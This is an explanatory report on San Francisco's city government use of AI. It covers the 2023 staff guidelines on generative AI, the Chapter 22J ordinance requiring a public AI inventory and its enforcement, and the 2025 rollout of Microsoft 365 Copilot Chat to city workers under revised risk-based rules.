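# San Francisco city government's use of AI: the staff guidelines, the inventory ordinance and the Copilot rollout

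## What did San Francisco first tell its staff about generative AI?

San Francisco's city government began to set rules for its own use of artificial intelligence in late 2023, when it issued staff guidelines on generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces new text, code, images or sound in response to a request. A December 2024 ordinance required departments to disclose their AI tools in a public inventory. In July 2025, the city gave about 30,000 workers access to an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

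### A city with many IT departments

San Francisco is California's only consolidated city and county, according to the San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *2022-2023 Civil Grand Jury Handbook*, so one government runs both city services, such as libraries and buses, and county services, such as public health and welfare. An elected mayor heads the executive branch and appoints most department heads. The elected 11-member Board of Supervisors passes ordinances, which the mayor can veto. Voters also elect the heads of several other offices, including the sheriff, the district attorney and the assessor-recorder.

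The City and County of San Francisco (2010) created the post of chief information officer (CIO) and authorized the City Administrator to fill it with the mayor's concurrence. The CIO directs the Department of Technology (DT), which runs shared technology. The City Administrator, who leads the central administrative office, chairs the Committee on Information Technology (COIT). The City and County of San Francisco's Administrative Code gives COIT 16 voting members, most of them department heads, who approve citywide technology policies and monitor whether departments comply. COIT changed only its name in July 2026, from "Committee" to "Council", according to the San Francisco Council on Information Technology's *Draft Minutes Council on Information Technology Meeting* (2026).

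The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, counts more than 50 city departments. Most have IT staff who do not report to the CIO. The city has complained about this arrangement for years. In the findings of its technology ordinance, the City and County of San Francisco (2010) criticised departments for buying "uncoordinated and duplicative" technology on their own. Government Technology, in *Report San Francisco IT Inefficient Siloed*, quoted an earlier report by the civil grand jury, a panel of 19 residents that investigates city government. According to that report, technology leaders in large departments found the Department of Technology slow and costly, and used this to justify acting on their own.

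In August 2025, the San Francisco Office of the Mayor (2025), the City Administrator and DT agreed with a grand jury that this "federated" structure makes technology harder to govern, but they still thought departments should make their own purchases. City Administrator Carmen Chu was still writing of "fragmentation" in April 2026, in the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Information & Communications Technology Plan* (2026). Any citywide rule on AI therefore has to reach staff through dozens of departments, each with its own managers and IT shop.

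In mid-2023 San Francisco had no rule for its staff on generative AI. For *ChatGPT was born in San Francisco*, a San Francisco Chronicle article, DiFeliciantonio (2023) asked departments for their AI policies and found that almost none had one. The exception was the City Attorney's Office, which pointed to language in some vendor contracts that bars companies from training machine-learning programs on city data. Mayor London Breed's spokesman said she had asked the City Administrator's Office to lead the writing of guidelines. Beth Noveck, a Northeastern University professor and former chief innovation officer of New Jersey, told the paper that a city without at least some guidelines nine months after ChatGPT's release was behind the curve.

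### Who wrote the guidelines, and what they covered

Digital & Data Services, DT and COIT led the drafting of the City Administrator's Office's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2023). They first reviewed what other governments had issued: the cities of Boston and San José, California Governor Gavin Newsom's office, the White House's science and technology office, and the United Kingdom. The City Administrator's Office finished revising the guidelines on November 9, 2023, took them to COIT a week later and released them on December 11.

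San Francisco's top three rules are nearly identical to the three that Santiago Garces, Boston's chief information officer, stresses in InnovateUS's *Public service professionals learn how to write generative AI use policy*: check the output, disclose the use of AI, and keep private information out of prompts. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) had taken a middle course between banning the tools and allowing unrestricted use, and San Francisco did the same. StateScoop's *San Jose, Calif., publishes generative AI guidelines* reports that San José staff had to record their use of generative AI on a form. San Francisco didn't require a form but asked staff to disclose their use in the finished work.

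The guidelines covered everyone working on the city's behalf, including contractors, consultants, volunteers and vendors, but they applied only to generative AI. The city had used predictive AI for years. The office called this "discriminative" machine learning and distinguished it from generative AI by what the software produces. A predictive model estimates a quantity or assigns an item to a known category. San Francisco's 311 service, which takes residents' non-emergency requests, uses one to sort the photos and descriptions people send in. The assessor-recorder uses another to predict property prices and identify properties that need a full appraisal. A generative model composes something new. The language model behind a chatbot repeatedly predicts a likely next word from patterns in a vast body of text, so it can produce a likely sentence that is false.

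The guidelines' scope was sensible for advice about chatbots, but it excluded a good deal, including models that help decide whose property gets a new appraisal. Such a model may matter more to a resident than a memo drafted with ChatGPT.

### Three rules and the reasons for them

The office told staff to always review and fact-check AI output before using it, because generated content looks authoritative and polished, and people tend to accept it at face value. The tools may also answer the same factual question inconsistently, and they can reproduce the gender, racial and political biases in the internet text they were trained on. The office wanted the reviewer to know both the subject and the common mistakes of generative AI, so a quick proofread would not be enough.

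The office told staff to always disclose their use of generative AI. It reasoned that errors and biases do more harm when readers aren't told that AI was involved. One of its sample notices was "FYI, I used ChatGPT to revise this email", which suggests that even light editing counted.

The office also told staff never to enter sensitive information into a public tool, meaning one that anyone can use. The company that makes the tool, and in some cases other members of the public, can see what users type. Staff were to assume that every prompt becomes training data, and to leave out any information the city could not release in full to the public. The office added that information, once entered, becomes part of the public record, but how prompts should be filed and kept remained unsettled. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Minutes Committee on Information Technology Meeting*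 (2023) records a suggestion from David Pilpel, a member of the public, that the city look at how AI might affect the retention and classification of records.

The office added a longer list of do's and don'ts to these three rules, and the first "do" was "Try it out!" Staff could experiment with drafting and reformatting text and with making explanatory images, as long as they used public information. Before using generative AI in a program or service, they had to work with their department's IT team and test the use thoroughly. They were not to ask the tools to find facts or make decisions without expert human review, since a wrong answer could lead to a wrong decision about a resident. They also could not hide their use of the tools from colleagues or the public. Here the office had in mind software that transcribes conversations or translates them as people speak.

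The strictest rule covered fabricated people. Staff could not make a fake photo or recording of a real official or resident (a "deepfake"), even if they disclosed it. The same ban covered invented San Franciscans and made-up survey respondents. The office gave no separate reason for the rule, though its list of risks includes content falsely attributed to official city sources. Disclosure was probably not enough because people can easily share a picture or clip without its caption.

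The guidelines gave departmental IT leaders separate advice. Generative AI can be built into ordinary office software without users noticing, so IT leaders were to find out which of their products contained it and explain the risks to their teams. They were to include questions about it in procurement solicitations and press vendors for documentation of data sources, methods and validation. They were also to test any public chatbot thoroughly and plan for residents who speak other languages. The office asked them to start collecting examples of use and be ready to report them in a public forum, which is the closest the guidelines come to the later inventory.

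### A letter to a resident

Suppose a caseworker wants the free version of ChatGPT to turn notes on a family's benefits case into a letter asking for missing documents.

The caseworker may not paste in the notes, because they contain private information that the city could not publish, and the caseworker has to assume that the company can read them. Deleting the family's name may not be enough, because an address or an illness can also identify people, and the office gave no procedure for anonymizing records.

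The caseworker may instead describe the letter in general terms, using public information about the program, and ask for a draft in plain language. The office's recommended uses included writing first drafts and changing a text's reading level. The caseworker then adds the name, case details and deadline by hand, outside ChatGPT. If the draft lists which documents the city accepts, someone who knows the program has to confirm the list. If the caseworker asked ChatGPT whether the family still qualifies, they would be asking it for a decision and could not rely on the answer without expert review.

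The caseworker must disclose in the finished letter that ChatGPT helped write it. If the caseworker's unit wants to produce all its letters this way, that counts as service delivery, so the unit must first involve the IT team and allow a period of testing. The caseworker remains responsible if a deadline in the letter is wrong.

### Guidance without a penalty

The office called the guidelines preliminary. Generative AI was new and state and federal rules were still being developed, so the office decided to keep studying the field before issuing anything stricter. COIT can approve citywide technology policy, but at its November meeting it heard the guidelines as a discussion item and did not vote on them.

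The guidelines include no penalties, no enforcing officer and no procedure for reporting a breach. Any legal force they have comes from older rules, which the office cited under the ban on entering sensitive information: the privacy policy in the city charter, the Administrative Code's section on nondisclosure of private information, the conduct code's section on confidential city information, and the employee handbook. The city's data classification standard helps staff judge what is sensitive. An employee who pastes a client's file into ChatGPT may therefore break existing confidentiality rules. The office cited no comparable law for employees who fail to disclose that they used the tool.

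Departments could add requirements of their own, and the police did. Chief William Scott passed the guidance on in notice 24-009, the San Francisco Police Department's *Generative AI Guidelines for City Staff*, published on January 11, 2024. The notice repeats the three rules and gave all members of the department, sworn and civilian, 30 days to acknowledge it electronically. Those whose duties it affects are responsible for complying. It runs until January 11, 2027, eighteen months after the City and County of San Francisco replaced the 2023 text with a new version of its *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*.

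Staff received different instructions about when to consult IT. The 2023 guidelines let them experiment with generative AI and required them to talk to IT only before using it in a program or service. Scott asked members to work with IT before using it in their work at all, and the City and County of San Francisco's *Guidance for City staff using generative AI tools*, a web page announcing the guidelines, contained the same request. San Francisco Digital Services, which looks after the city's websites, repeats the three rules in its *AI Guidelines* and adds a note for its editors that content intended for the public is not sensitive.

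### Reception and unfinished work

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at St. Thomas University in Florida, criticized the guidelines in a Chronicle story that Government Technology ran in January 2024 as *A Look at San Francisco's AI Rules for City Workers*. He said that they "tiptoe in the right direction" but leave employees unsure when and how to use the tools. He argued that staff needed formal training at a minimum. He would have preferred the city to ban any generative tool that outside experts had not yet examined and to adopt binding rules soon. He contrasted the city's caution here with its "bold" ban on facial recognition by government agencies.

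Part of this is persuasive. "Work with your department IT team" is little help if that team knows no more about generative AI than the person asking. The complaint about clarity is weaker for the rule on sensitive information, which a caseworker can apply without training. Frazier also disagreed about experimentation with Noveck, who had told the Chronicle six months earlier that governments would not discover the problems "unless we try it". He objected to city workers learning to use generative AI unsupervised on public business, not to their using it at all, and he gave San Francisco credit for admitting that everyone would.

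Employment lawyers at Epstein Becker & Green were milder. Their National Law Review article, *San Francisco Releases Generative AI Guidelines for City Workers* (2024), called the guidelines limited in scope but recommended them to private employers as one of many points of reference.

Several of Frazier's demands were already on the city's list of next steps. The office promised more detailed guidelines, staff training, principles for ethical use, a process for monitoring the effects of AI, and new purchasing procedures. It also promised a comprehensive survey of how departments were using AI or proposed to use it. *Committee on Information Technology Regular Meeting* (2023), the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's slides for its November meeting, assigns that survey jointly to the Mayor's Office, the City Administrator's Office and DT as work for 2024. Committee members noted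 that the work would take a collective effort because the city had no AI division and no central place for coordination. They suggested a subcommittee with experts from each department.

A year later, the public still had no such catalogue. In December 2024, the local news site Gazetteer SF published *No one really knows how San Francisco's government is using AI*, a story about the ordinance that would legally require disclosure.

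## What does the inventory ordinance require, and how is it enforced?

Hillary Ronen, then the supervisor for District 9, wrote the ordinance after she asked which AI programs the city used and learned that nobody knew. She told Gazetteer SF that even the Department of Technology "had no idea what AI the city was using", partly because most departments have their own IT units. She proposed a public list of the programs and called the measure "basically just a transparency bill" in Government Technology's *S.F. Bill Calls for Inventory of AI Tools City Uses* (October 2024), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story.

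Michael Makstman, who had recently become chief information officer, would have to compile the list. He said the bill grew out of the city's AI working group, which had helped produce the staff guidelines. He planned to hire a director of emerging technologies to help with the work.

### How the bill shrank

Besides an inventory, Ronen's first version would have required Makstman to write an impact assessment of each AI program within a year, covering whether it could displace workers, make biased decisions, create security risks or intrude on privacy. Ronen wanted labor and privacy experts to contribute. The Department of Technology would also have written standards for buying new AI. When she introduced the bill on October 15, its title in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Legislation Introduced at Roll Call* (2024) included both the assessments and the purchasing standards.

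Three weeks later, on November 5, Ronen introduced a substitute bill whose title no longer mentioned impact assessments or purchasing standards. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors listed it as covering an inventory, reporting requirements and enforcement. The final ordinance contains neither the assessments nor the standards, and removing them was the biggest change to the bill. Each department now describes its own tools, which the CIO would have assessed under the first version.

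The Rules Committee made smaller changes on November 18, after hearing from Ronen, Makstman and one member of the public, who opposed the bill. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that the committee moved a phrase about effects on "the employment and/or working conditions of City workers" from the question on the public's rights to the question on job losses. Departments still had to disclose the same information, but the information about jobs was now in one answer.

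The committee also tightened an exception for internal tools by renaming it from "Internal Efficiencies" to "Internal Administration" and deleting a reference to enhancing "departmental productivity". Vendors promise that nearly every AI product will make staff more productive, so the deletion gives departments a little less room to claim the exception.

The full Board passed the ordinance 10 to 0 on December 3 and again on December 10. Ronen told Gazetteer SF that it had been "surprisingly easy" and that the bill "just glided on through", which she took as a sign that policymakers were only beginning to realize how important AI is. The bill probably also passed easily because it no longer required much beyond disclosure. Ronen, who was about to leave office, still hoped the city would develop explicit processes for buying and using AI.

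### What the union wanted

SEIU 1021, a union that represents 16,000 city workers, including janitors and nurses, gave Ronen positive feedback on the bill. According to Government Technology, the union expected the disclosures to show it which AI clauses to seek in contract negotiations. The union's president, Theresa Rutherford, worried that AI would gradually reduce workers' duties or automatically eliminate certain types of people from hiring pools. She said the legislation would let the union make sure the city did not use AI to remove workers from the workplace.

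Rutherford was speaking about the first version, which included impact assessments and promised labor input. The final ordinance gives the union information it can use in bargaining, but no role in assessing tools or power to object to them.

### Who must disclose what

Ordinance 288-24 created Chapter 22J of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), which defines AI as "an engineered or machine-based system" that varies in its autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. A payroll program that multiplies hours by a wage is not AI under this definition, because it follows fixed instructions rather than inferring its outputs. The definition does cover the assessor-recorder's model for predicting property prices, which the 2023 guidelines left out.

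Chapter 22J, the inventory ordinance, requires the head of each department to disclose the AI technologies that the department has bought, borrowed or received as a gift, even if it paid nothing, as in a free trial. "Department" includes boards, commissions, agencies and individual officials, so the elected sheriff and district attorney are covered. Chapter 19B, the separate surveillance-technology law, also applies. Unlike Chapter 22J, it lets those two officials avoid some of its requirements by stating in writing that compliance would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions.

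The list of department heads' duties does not mention software that a department builds itself. But another part of Chapter 22J requires the finished inventory to include "any and all AI technology used by the City", so the Board presumably meant to cover that software too. A department head who read only the list of duties could overlook software built in-house.

The department answers 22 questions about each tool. The Board expects departments to get the first 16 answers from the vendor and work out the last six themselves, but does not require them to do either.

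| Subject | What the department discloses | Expected source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name and vendor; function; intended use; setting in which staff will use it | Vendor |
| Data | Training data; data the tool generates; whether a vendor or third party can train its own systems on data the tool collects | Vendor |
| Workings and accuracy | How the tool works; what it optimizes for and how accurate it is; conditions that help or harm its performance; conditions of past testing | Vendor |
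| Bias | Whether anyone has tested for bias, with results; where people can report bias or errors | Vendor |
| Oversight | Level of human oversight; procedures for monitoring and communicating adverse incidents | Vendor |
| People and rights | Who will interact with the tool; effects on the public's rights, opportunities and access to services; usability for people with disabilities | Department |
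| Jobs | Whether the tool may replace jobs or affect employment and working conditions | Department |
| Reasons and risks | Why the city needs the tool; its risks and the steps to reduce them | Department |

This division of labor makes sense for training data, which a department may have no other way to learn about, but less sense for human oversight. Although a vendor can describe how it designed the product, only the department knows whether an employee checks the output before acting on it.

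The ordinance requires departments to submit answers but places no duty on vendors to provide them. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, the page for the published data, nonetheless describes Chapter 22J as requiring answers from "departments and vendors". If a vendor declines to explain its training data, the department must still facilitate a "timely and accurate response", and the ordinance gives it no new way to get one.

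The ordinance also does not require a tool to perform well. A department must disclose whether anyone has tested it for racial or gender bias, but can comply by reporting that no one has. Numerical measures of accuracy are preferred but not required. Saira Hussain, an attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, praised the city for being proactive. But she told Gazetteer SF that she hoped the ordinance would lead to a requirement to analyze the technologies and their deficiencies, rather than a self-reported survey. Ronen's first version of the ordinance had come closer to requiring such analysis.

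### The timetable

The ordinance took effect in January 2025, 30 days after enactment. The CIO had six months, until July 18, 2025, to collect answers and begin publishing them on DataSF, the city's open-data site. The inventory had to be complete within a year, by January 19, 2026.

By the one-year deadline, the CIO also had to add tools that the city was still acquiring. These entries should go up before the city acquires or uses a tool, so that residents and supervisors can raise concerns while the city can still change its plans. The city does not have to wait for comments or answer them. If it never obtains the tool, or later stops using it, the CIO removes the entry. The live inventory therefore lists current and planned tools, and a reader would need an older copy to see what the city used three years ago.

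Departments must tell the Department of Technology when published information changes. The city also describes the inventory as an annual submission.

The CIO must submit a separate AI Technology Report to the Board of Supervisors within the first year and every two years after that, along with a resolution to accept it. The ordinance requires the report to cover "all AI technologies used by the City" but specifies almost nothing else about its contents.

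### Two exceptions

The first exception covers AI used solely to improve internal administrative processes, if it does not affect rights or staffing decisions or make substantive changes to a department's decisions or services. The Board of Supervisors listed examples including coding support, data analysis, image creation, transcription, email sorting and spellcheck.

The second exception covers AI used solely for internal cybersecurity, such as intrusion detection and threat monitoring. It does not apply if the tool involves surveillance of the public, or makes decisions or takes similar actions that affect the public's rights or safety.

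The word "solely" limits both exceptions, so a department cannot exempt a product just because most of its uses are clerical. The listed examples are types of software, but the conditions concern what the software affects, so a tool can match an example and still not qualify. "Data analysis" is on the list, for instance, but it could mean a chart of printer costs or a ranking of neighborhoods for inspections. The ranking would affect services, so it belongs in the inventory. The department makes that judgment first, and if it decides that a tool is exempt, the public may never learn of the decision.

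Read literally, the exceptions apply only to the inventory. The AI Technology Report has none, so it should also include spellcheckers and security software.

COIT can change the 22 questions and the exceptions on the CIO's recommendation, without a vote of the Board of Supervisors. This is useful because AI products change faster than the Administrative Code. But COIT could also remove a difficult question or widen an exception, and most of its voting members head departments that have to answer the questions. A 2025 Board resolution quotes the civil grand jury's finding that COIT consists mostly of "non-technical leaders" and has too little authority over departments' technology plans, though it has considerable authority over the inventory's content.

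### Three tools under the ordinance

The photo classifier in the 311 app belongs in the inventory. The exception for internal administration does not apply because the classifier affects a public service. The department would disclose that the model was trained on years of service requests, and how often it picks the right category. It might report that dark or blurry photos reduce accuracy. For human oversight, it would explain whether a person checks the category before the city sends a crew. It would also have to consider whether a wrong category delays help for some residents more than others, and whether the classifier takes over work 311 staff used to do.

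A tool that only checks spelling is exempt, since spellcheck is one of the listed examples. If the human resources department later turns on a feature that scores job applicants' cover letters, the product affects staffing decisions and the department has to disclose it, even if everyone else in city government uses it only to catch typos.

The ordinance exempts a network-intrusion monitor from the inventory as long as the city uses it only to defend its own systems. The Board included this exemption even though the ordinance's findings list the Department of Technology's use of such a monitor as the first of three examples of city AI. The exemption would no longer apply if the department also used the monitor to track what members of the public did on city Wi-Fi. The text is less clear about monitoring employees, because it rules out only surveillance "of the public".

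### What happens if a department leaves something out

If 311 had omitted its photo classifier from the inventory, anyone could have notified the CIO in writing. The CIO would have forwarded a copy of the notice to the department, which would have had 30 days from the CIO's receipt of the notice to correct the omission.

If the department did nothing, the CIO would decide whether the complaint was valid and, if so, include it in a quarterly report to the Board. The Board would then have 60 days to schedule a hearing before its Government Audit and Oversight Committee, where the department head would have to present a plan for complying. Up to about six months could pass between the notice and the hearing.

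This procedure has weak points. It covers only tools missing from the inventory, so a resident cannot use it to challenge an empty or misleading answer about a listed tool. The person complaining also has to know about a tool the city has not disclosed, so city employees and their unions are the most likely to use it. The Board also left the Controller's existing whistleblower program open to them. The CIO decides which complaints are valid, including any against the Department of Technology, which he runs.

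The Controller, the city's chief financial officer and auditor, also reviews every department's inventory response each year and tells the Board by letter whether the department has complied. This review can cover more than a resident's complaint can, because departments must answer accurately as well as list their tools. The ordinance does not require the Controller to test the tools or check vendors' accuracy figures.

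Neither route leads to a fine. The ordinance doesn't prohibit any use of AI, and a department that fails to disclose a tool can keep using it. Chapter 22J also doesn't make the city liable for damages when a tool left out of the inventory harms a resident. The main pressure on department heads is that they may have to explain the omission to supervisors in public. Makstman expected to rely on persuasion. "There is no gavel to bang on the table," he said in Government Technology, and he thought the best approach was to help departments understand the reasons for the inventory.

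Enforcement therefore depends on officials continuing to write reports and supervisors continuing to read them. But in July 2026 the Board voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance that reduces or removes many reporting duties across city government, according to Mission Local (2026). The ordinance changed audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years, over the objection of Jackie Fielder, who holds Ronen's old seat. The AI inventory is not among the more than 100 subjects in the bill's title on SF Quorum, a site that tracks city legislation, although the title also allows for unspecified "conforming amendments".

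## What did the Copilot rollout give city workers, and under what rules?

On July 14, 2025, four days before the city had to start publishing its AI inventory, Mayor Daniel Lurie made Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat available to nearly 30,000 city workers. The city had licensed and checked the chatbot, and new guidelines let staff enter much of the information that the 2023 guidelines, which advised them on using public chatbots with care, had excluded.

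### What staff received

Copilot Chat answers questions, drafts text and summarizes documents. At launch it ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a Microsoft cloud built for government customers. The city said in its announcement, *Mayor Lurie Brings AI Technology to San Francisco Government*, that the tool had passed its cybersecurity assessments. The city also had a business associate agreement for it, the contract that US health privacy law requires before a hospital lets a vendor handle patient records. San Francisco runs a public hospital, and the announcement mentions nurses first among the workers who would benefit. Tamara Lenhoff, a pharmacist at the hospital, said AI already helped her write clearer patient education materials.

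Microsoft also sells a more capable product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which costs extra for each user and can search that person's work emails, files and meetings. Copilot Chat works mainly from the web and from whatever the user types, pastes or uploads. A social worker who wants a summary of a month of emails about a client can ask the paid version to find them, but has to collect them by hand for Copilot Chat. This makes Copilot Chat less useful but somewhat safer, since it can't search for files that the social worker was given access to by mistake. The City of San Francisco's web page for staff, *Responsible Use of AI in City Government*, lists the two as separate tools.

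Copilot Chat came with the city's existing Microsoft licence at no added cost, but training still took staff time. DT and Microsoft planned five weeks of workshops and office hours, and the nonprofit InnovateUS supplied courses on using AI responsibly in government. InnovateUS's founder, Beth Noveck, had suggested in 2023 that San Francisco was lagging. She applauded the city's "continued leadership" in the announcement, but by then she was also a partner of the city.

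### Five hours a week

The city's evidence that AI would save time came from a pilot that ran from September 2024 to February 2025. More than 2,000 employees tested generative AI tools and reported gains of "up to five hours per week". They used the tools most for email, project planning, and research and summaries.

"Up to five hours" is a maximum, so it would be true even if one person saved five hours and everyone else saved ten minutes. The participants had volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. They also estimated the savings themselves, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without the tool or forget the time they spent checking its output. The figure shows that some volunteers found the tools very useful, but not how much time an average city worker would save or whether residents got anything sooner.

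The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Diya TV reported a statement by Jane Gong, DT's director of emerging technologies, that 70% of pilot users saved up to five hours a week, along with an extrapolation to 7.8 million hours. That total would require 30,000 workers to each save the full five hours in all 52 weeks of the year. By August 2026, a Bay City News article carried by Piedmont Exedra was reporting that 75% of participants saved "an average of" five hours a week, not "up to" five. This would be a much stronger result, but the article also dates the city's guidelines to the summer of 2024, when the city released none, so the wording of the original announcement is safer to use.

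A British trial gives a better idea of a typical saving. In the Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025), civil servants using the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or just over two hours in a five-day week. That figure is also self-reported, and these users had the more capable product.

San Francisco's pilot probably did not test Copilot Chat, or at least not mainly. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive treated it as a trial of Copilot Chat, but the city's announcement refers only to "generative AI tools". Four weeks later, the San Francisco Mayor's Office (2025) wrote of "our recent ChatGPT pilot" in a reply to the civil grand jury. The difference may not matter much for simple jobs such as shortening an email, since the city's version of ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4o in mid-2025. But the announcement contains no results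 for Copilot Chat itself.

Data security is a better argument for the rollout than the five hours. According to the Bay City News article, a DT survey before the pilot found that 75% of the workers surveyed already used AI in their daily work. If many of them were using public chatbots, giving them a licensed one protects city data even if it saves no time. City Administrator Carmen Chu made a version of this argument at the launch, when she said the city's own platform offered security while giving workers "a space to experiment and learn".

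### New guidelines, sorted by risk

DT's Emerging Technology Team wrote the 2025 guidelines with the AI Advisory Committee, a working group of city staff. The team used ChatGPT to help draft them and disclosed this at the end, naming the model and the month. The glossary still included Bard, a chatbot Google had renamed Gemini more than a year earlier.

In the guidelines, the San Francisco City Administrator's Office separates enterprise tools, which the city has licensed and configured, from public tools. It then sorts the uses of enterprise tools by risk.

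Low-risk uses are internal: drafting emails and memos, summarizing meetings and documents, outlining, and writing or fixing code. Staff should only summarize material they already know, so they can spot mistakes, and should only generate code in a programming language they understand. They don't have to disclose these uses.

Medium- to high-risk uses affect the public or involve sensitive work. Examples include writing or translating content for the public, drafting interview questions for hiring, and supporting decisions about services, enforcement or eligibility. For these uses, staff need deep knowledge of the subject, must watch for bias and correct it by hand, and may never let AI make the final decision. Their department must also document the use through the inventory process.

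People affected by such work must receive a direct notice if generative AI "substantially contributed" to it. The notice must say, in plain language and in several languages, that staff used generative AI. It must also name the tool and its version, confirm that staff reviewed the content, and give a contact for questions, appeals or corrections. The office did not define "substantially", so an employee who writes a letter and asks Copilot Chat to rework half of it has to decide whether the recipient must be notified.

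The 2023 bans on deepfakes and invented survey respondents remain in force. Staff also may not rely on AI to review legal or regulatory issues, or to create official documents without expert human review.

The middle category is too broad. The written rules require the same safeguards for translating a street fair flyer as for helping to decide who qualifies for food assistance, although a mistake in the second could leave a family without groceries. Translation also falls into two categories, with "improving language access" between staff and the public in the low-risk category and translating content for the public in the middle one. A clerk who uses Copilot Chat to answer a question in Cantonese at the counter could reasonably pick either.

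| Subject | 2023 guidelines | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal drafts | Disclose the use of AI | No disclosure |
| Work for the public | Disclose the use of AI | Direct notice if AI contributed substantially |
| Sensitive data | Never in a public tool | Never in a public tool; allowed in enterprise tools up to a set level |
| Public tools | Staff may experiment, using public information | Strongly discouraged; department must approve first |
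| Keeping prompts | Unsettled | 30 days for Copilot Chat, 90 for ChatGPT Enterprise |

The city gave up little by dropping disclosure for internal drafts, because colleagues would soon stop reading a line about ChatGPT at the end of every email. But a manager who bases a decision on an AI-written memo may not know to check it more closely. For letters and notices to residents, the 2025 rule sets stricter requirements for what a disclosure must contain, but no longer requires one for light editing.

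The more important change concerns sensitive data, which the city ranks in numbered levels. Staff may enter data up to Level 4 in Copilot Chat and in Snowflake, a data platform, but only up to Level 3 in ChatGPT Enterprise. Staff can therefore put more sensitive data into Copilot Chat than into ChatGPT, the product the pilot's users apparently tried. Health information may go only into tools with a business associate agreement, and only if the department approves.

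In 2023, a caseworker could not paste a family's case notes into ChatGPT. With the department's approval, the caseworker can now paste them into Copilot Chat and get back a nearly finished letter. The caseworker must check the letter and add the notice if Copilot Chat did a substantial part of the writing. The caseworker may also ask whether the family seems to qualify, as long as a person makes the final decision. The rule is weakest here, because a tired employee who approves whatever Copilot Chat suggests has formally made the decision.

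Residents can request public records, which may include prompts and answers. But if the family appeals after six weeks, the 30-day limit means the city may no longer have the exchange that produced the letter, unless someone saved it. Like the previous guidelines, the current ones include no penalty for breaking them.

### The grand jury's complaint and the city's replies

In June 2025, a month before the launch, San Francisco's civil grand jury published *Techs in the City: Government's Opportunity to Seize the AI Moment*. The jury found that worry about AI's risks had produced "an overly cautious approach" and that the city might miss chances to improve its services. The city presented Copilot Chat as building on the jury's recommendations, but it had finished its own pilot four months before the report, so it was probably already moving toward a rollout.

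On August 11, Mayor Lurie, the City Administrator and DT agreed with the jury's finding on caution, which criticized their own approach, but gave no explanation. Lurie also accepted the jury's main request, a citywide AI strategy by June 30, 2026. The jury wanted the strategy to set targets for using AI in city services and to cover ethics, data sharing, pilots, training and staffing. The Mayor's Office agreed to reflect these items but expected to leave specific staffing needs to the budget.

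DT declined two requests from the jury that would have made the rollout easier to judge. The first was for a plan that forecast demand for Copilot, ChatGPT and similar licences and identified ways to pay for them. DT replied that it would monitor use and consider the matter in its next budget. The second was for a report on whether the city's data was ready for AI tools that search internal files. DT refused because it was already modernizing the data. The jury had a point, because eight months later the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology admitted in its technology plan that the city still had no "single, unified approach to data management". This is a small problem for Copilot Chat, which works from what users give it, but a larger one for the paid Copilot.

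The city also refused to let the CIO and the emerging technologies director veto departments' technology purchases. DT and the contracting office turned down a review that might have produced standard contracts for AI vendors, saying existing purchasing reviews were robust.

The jury's boldest proposal was to abolish COIT and replace it with an advisory body under DT. According to the mayor's reply, the City Administrator, who chairs COIT, objected. The Board of Supervisors also rejected the idea, voting 11 to 0 on September 30. It argued in its *Board Response* (2025) that COIT was useful for coordinating projects and should have more authority to set standards for buying and deploying new technology. The mayor and the Board accepted a smaller change, a permanent COIT seat for the emerging technologies director by the end of 2025. COIT's *Draft Minutes* (2026) for April still did not list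 Gong as a member.

### Praise and doubts

The warmest comments on the launch appeared in the city's own announcement. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called Copilot "an important next step", and Supervisor Stephen Sherrill promised that Sundays would no longer be spent on pointless reports. Nicole Neditch of SPUR, a Bay Area policy group, welcomed the city's "thoughtful" expansion of access. None of the three addressed how well the tool worked, which they were unlikely to know on launch day.

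Fortune (2025) observed that Lurie and San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, were both promoting the kind of AI adoption the technology industry wants while also promising safeguards. Lurie had close ties to that industry, and Diya TV noted that he had put OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on his transition team. Those ties do not necessarily explain the choice of Copilot Chat, which came with a licence the city already held.

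Smart Cities Dive quoted Steven Tiell of the software company SAS, who had said of OpenAI's products for government that employees needed "robust AI fluency training". DT told the grand jury that its pilot-era workshops and other events had reached more than 4,000 city staff, or roughly one in eight of the workers who now had Copilot Chat.

The sharpest criticism, made the following year in an opinion piece in The Voice of San Francisco, was that the public knew little about how the rollout was working or what it really cost. The criticism is fair, since the announcement, the reply to the grand jury and the April 2026 technology plan all leave out how many employees use Copilot Chat. The jury had asked for a forecast of demand, which might have forced the city to work this out, but the city rejected the request.

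Unions' demands are clearer in San José. IFPTE Local 21, a union of professional and technical employees, asked that city in *IFPTE 21 Proposal #16* (2026) not to introduce AI until bargaining over it was finished, not to use AI to eliminate union members' work, and to involve a person in every decision on hiring, promotion or discipline. San Francisco's guidelines come close to meeting the last demand, since they forbid AI to make final decisions about individuals, but they don't address the first two. Lurie responded to such worries by saying that Copilot Chat would free staff for the work that matters most and enhance human judgment without replacing it.

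### From one chatbot to a workspace

Copilot Chat was meant to be a first phase. The city's staff page now lists it with the paid Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and includes tips on saving energy and water when using AI. DT also runs informal lunchtime sessions called "AI Food for Thought". In December 2025 it held a one-day forum for staff, the *SF AI Forum*, where Lurie gave the keynote.

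DT's next project is an AI Workspace, a secure site where staff can choose among approved models. COIT planned a test version by the end of 2026. In August the Bay City News article described DT as testing "its own AI model", which officials hoped to expand across the city in 2027. This may be the same project, described loosely. Michael Makstman, the CIO, said that paying for so many separate models had become expensive and that departments often had similar problems. He wanted a much higher standard for AI tools that the public uses directly, because a wrong answer could affect a family's food or health care. Copilot Chat already reaches the public indirectly when employees use it to draft letters or web pages.

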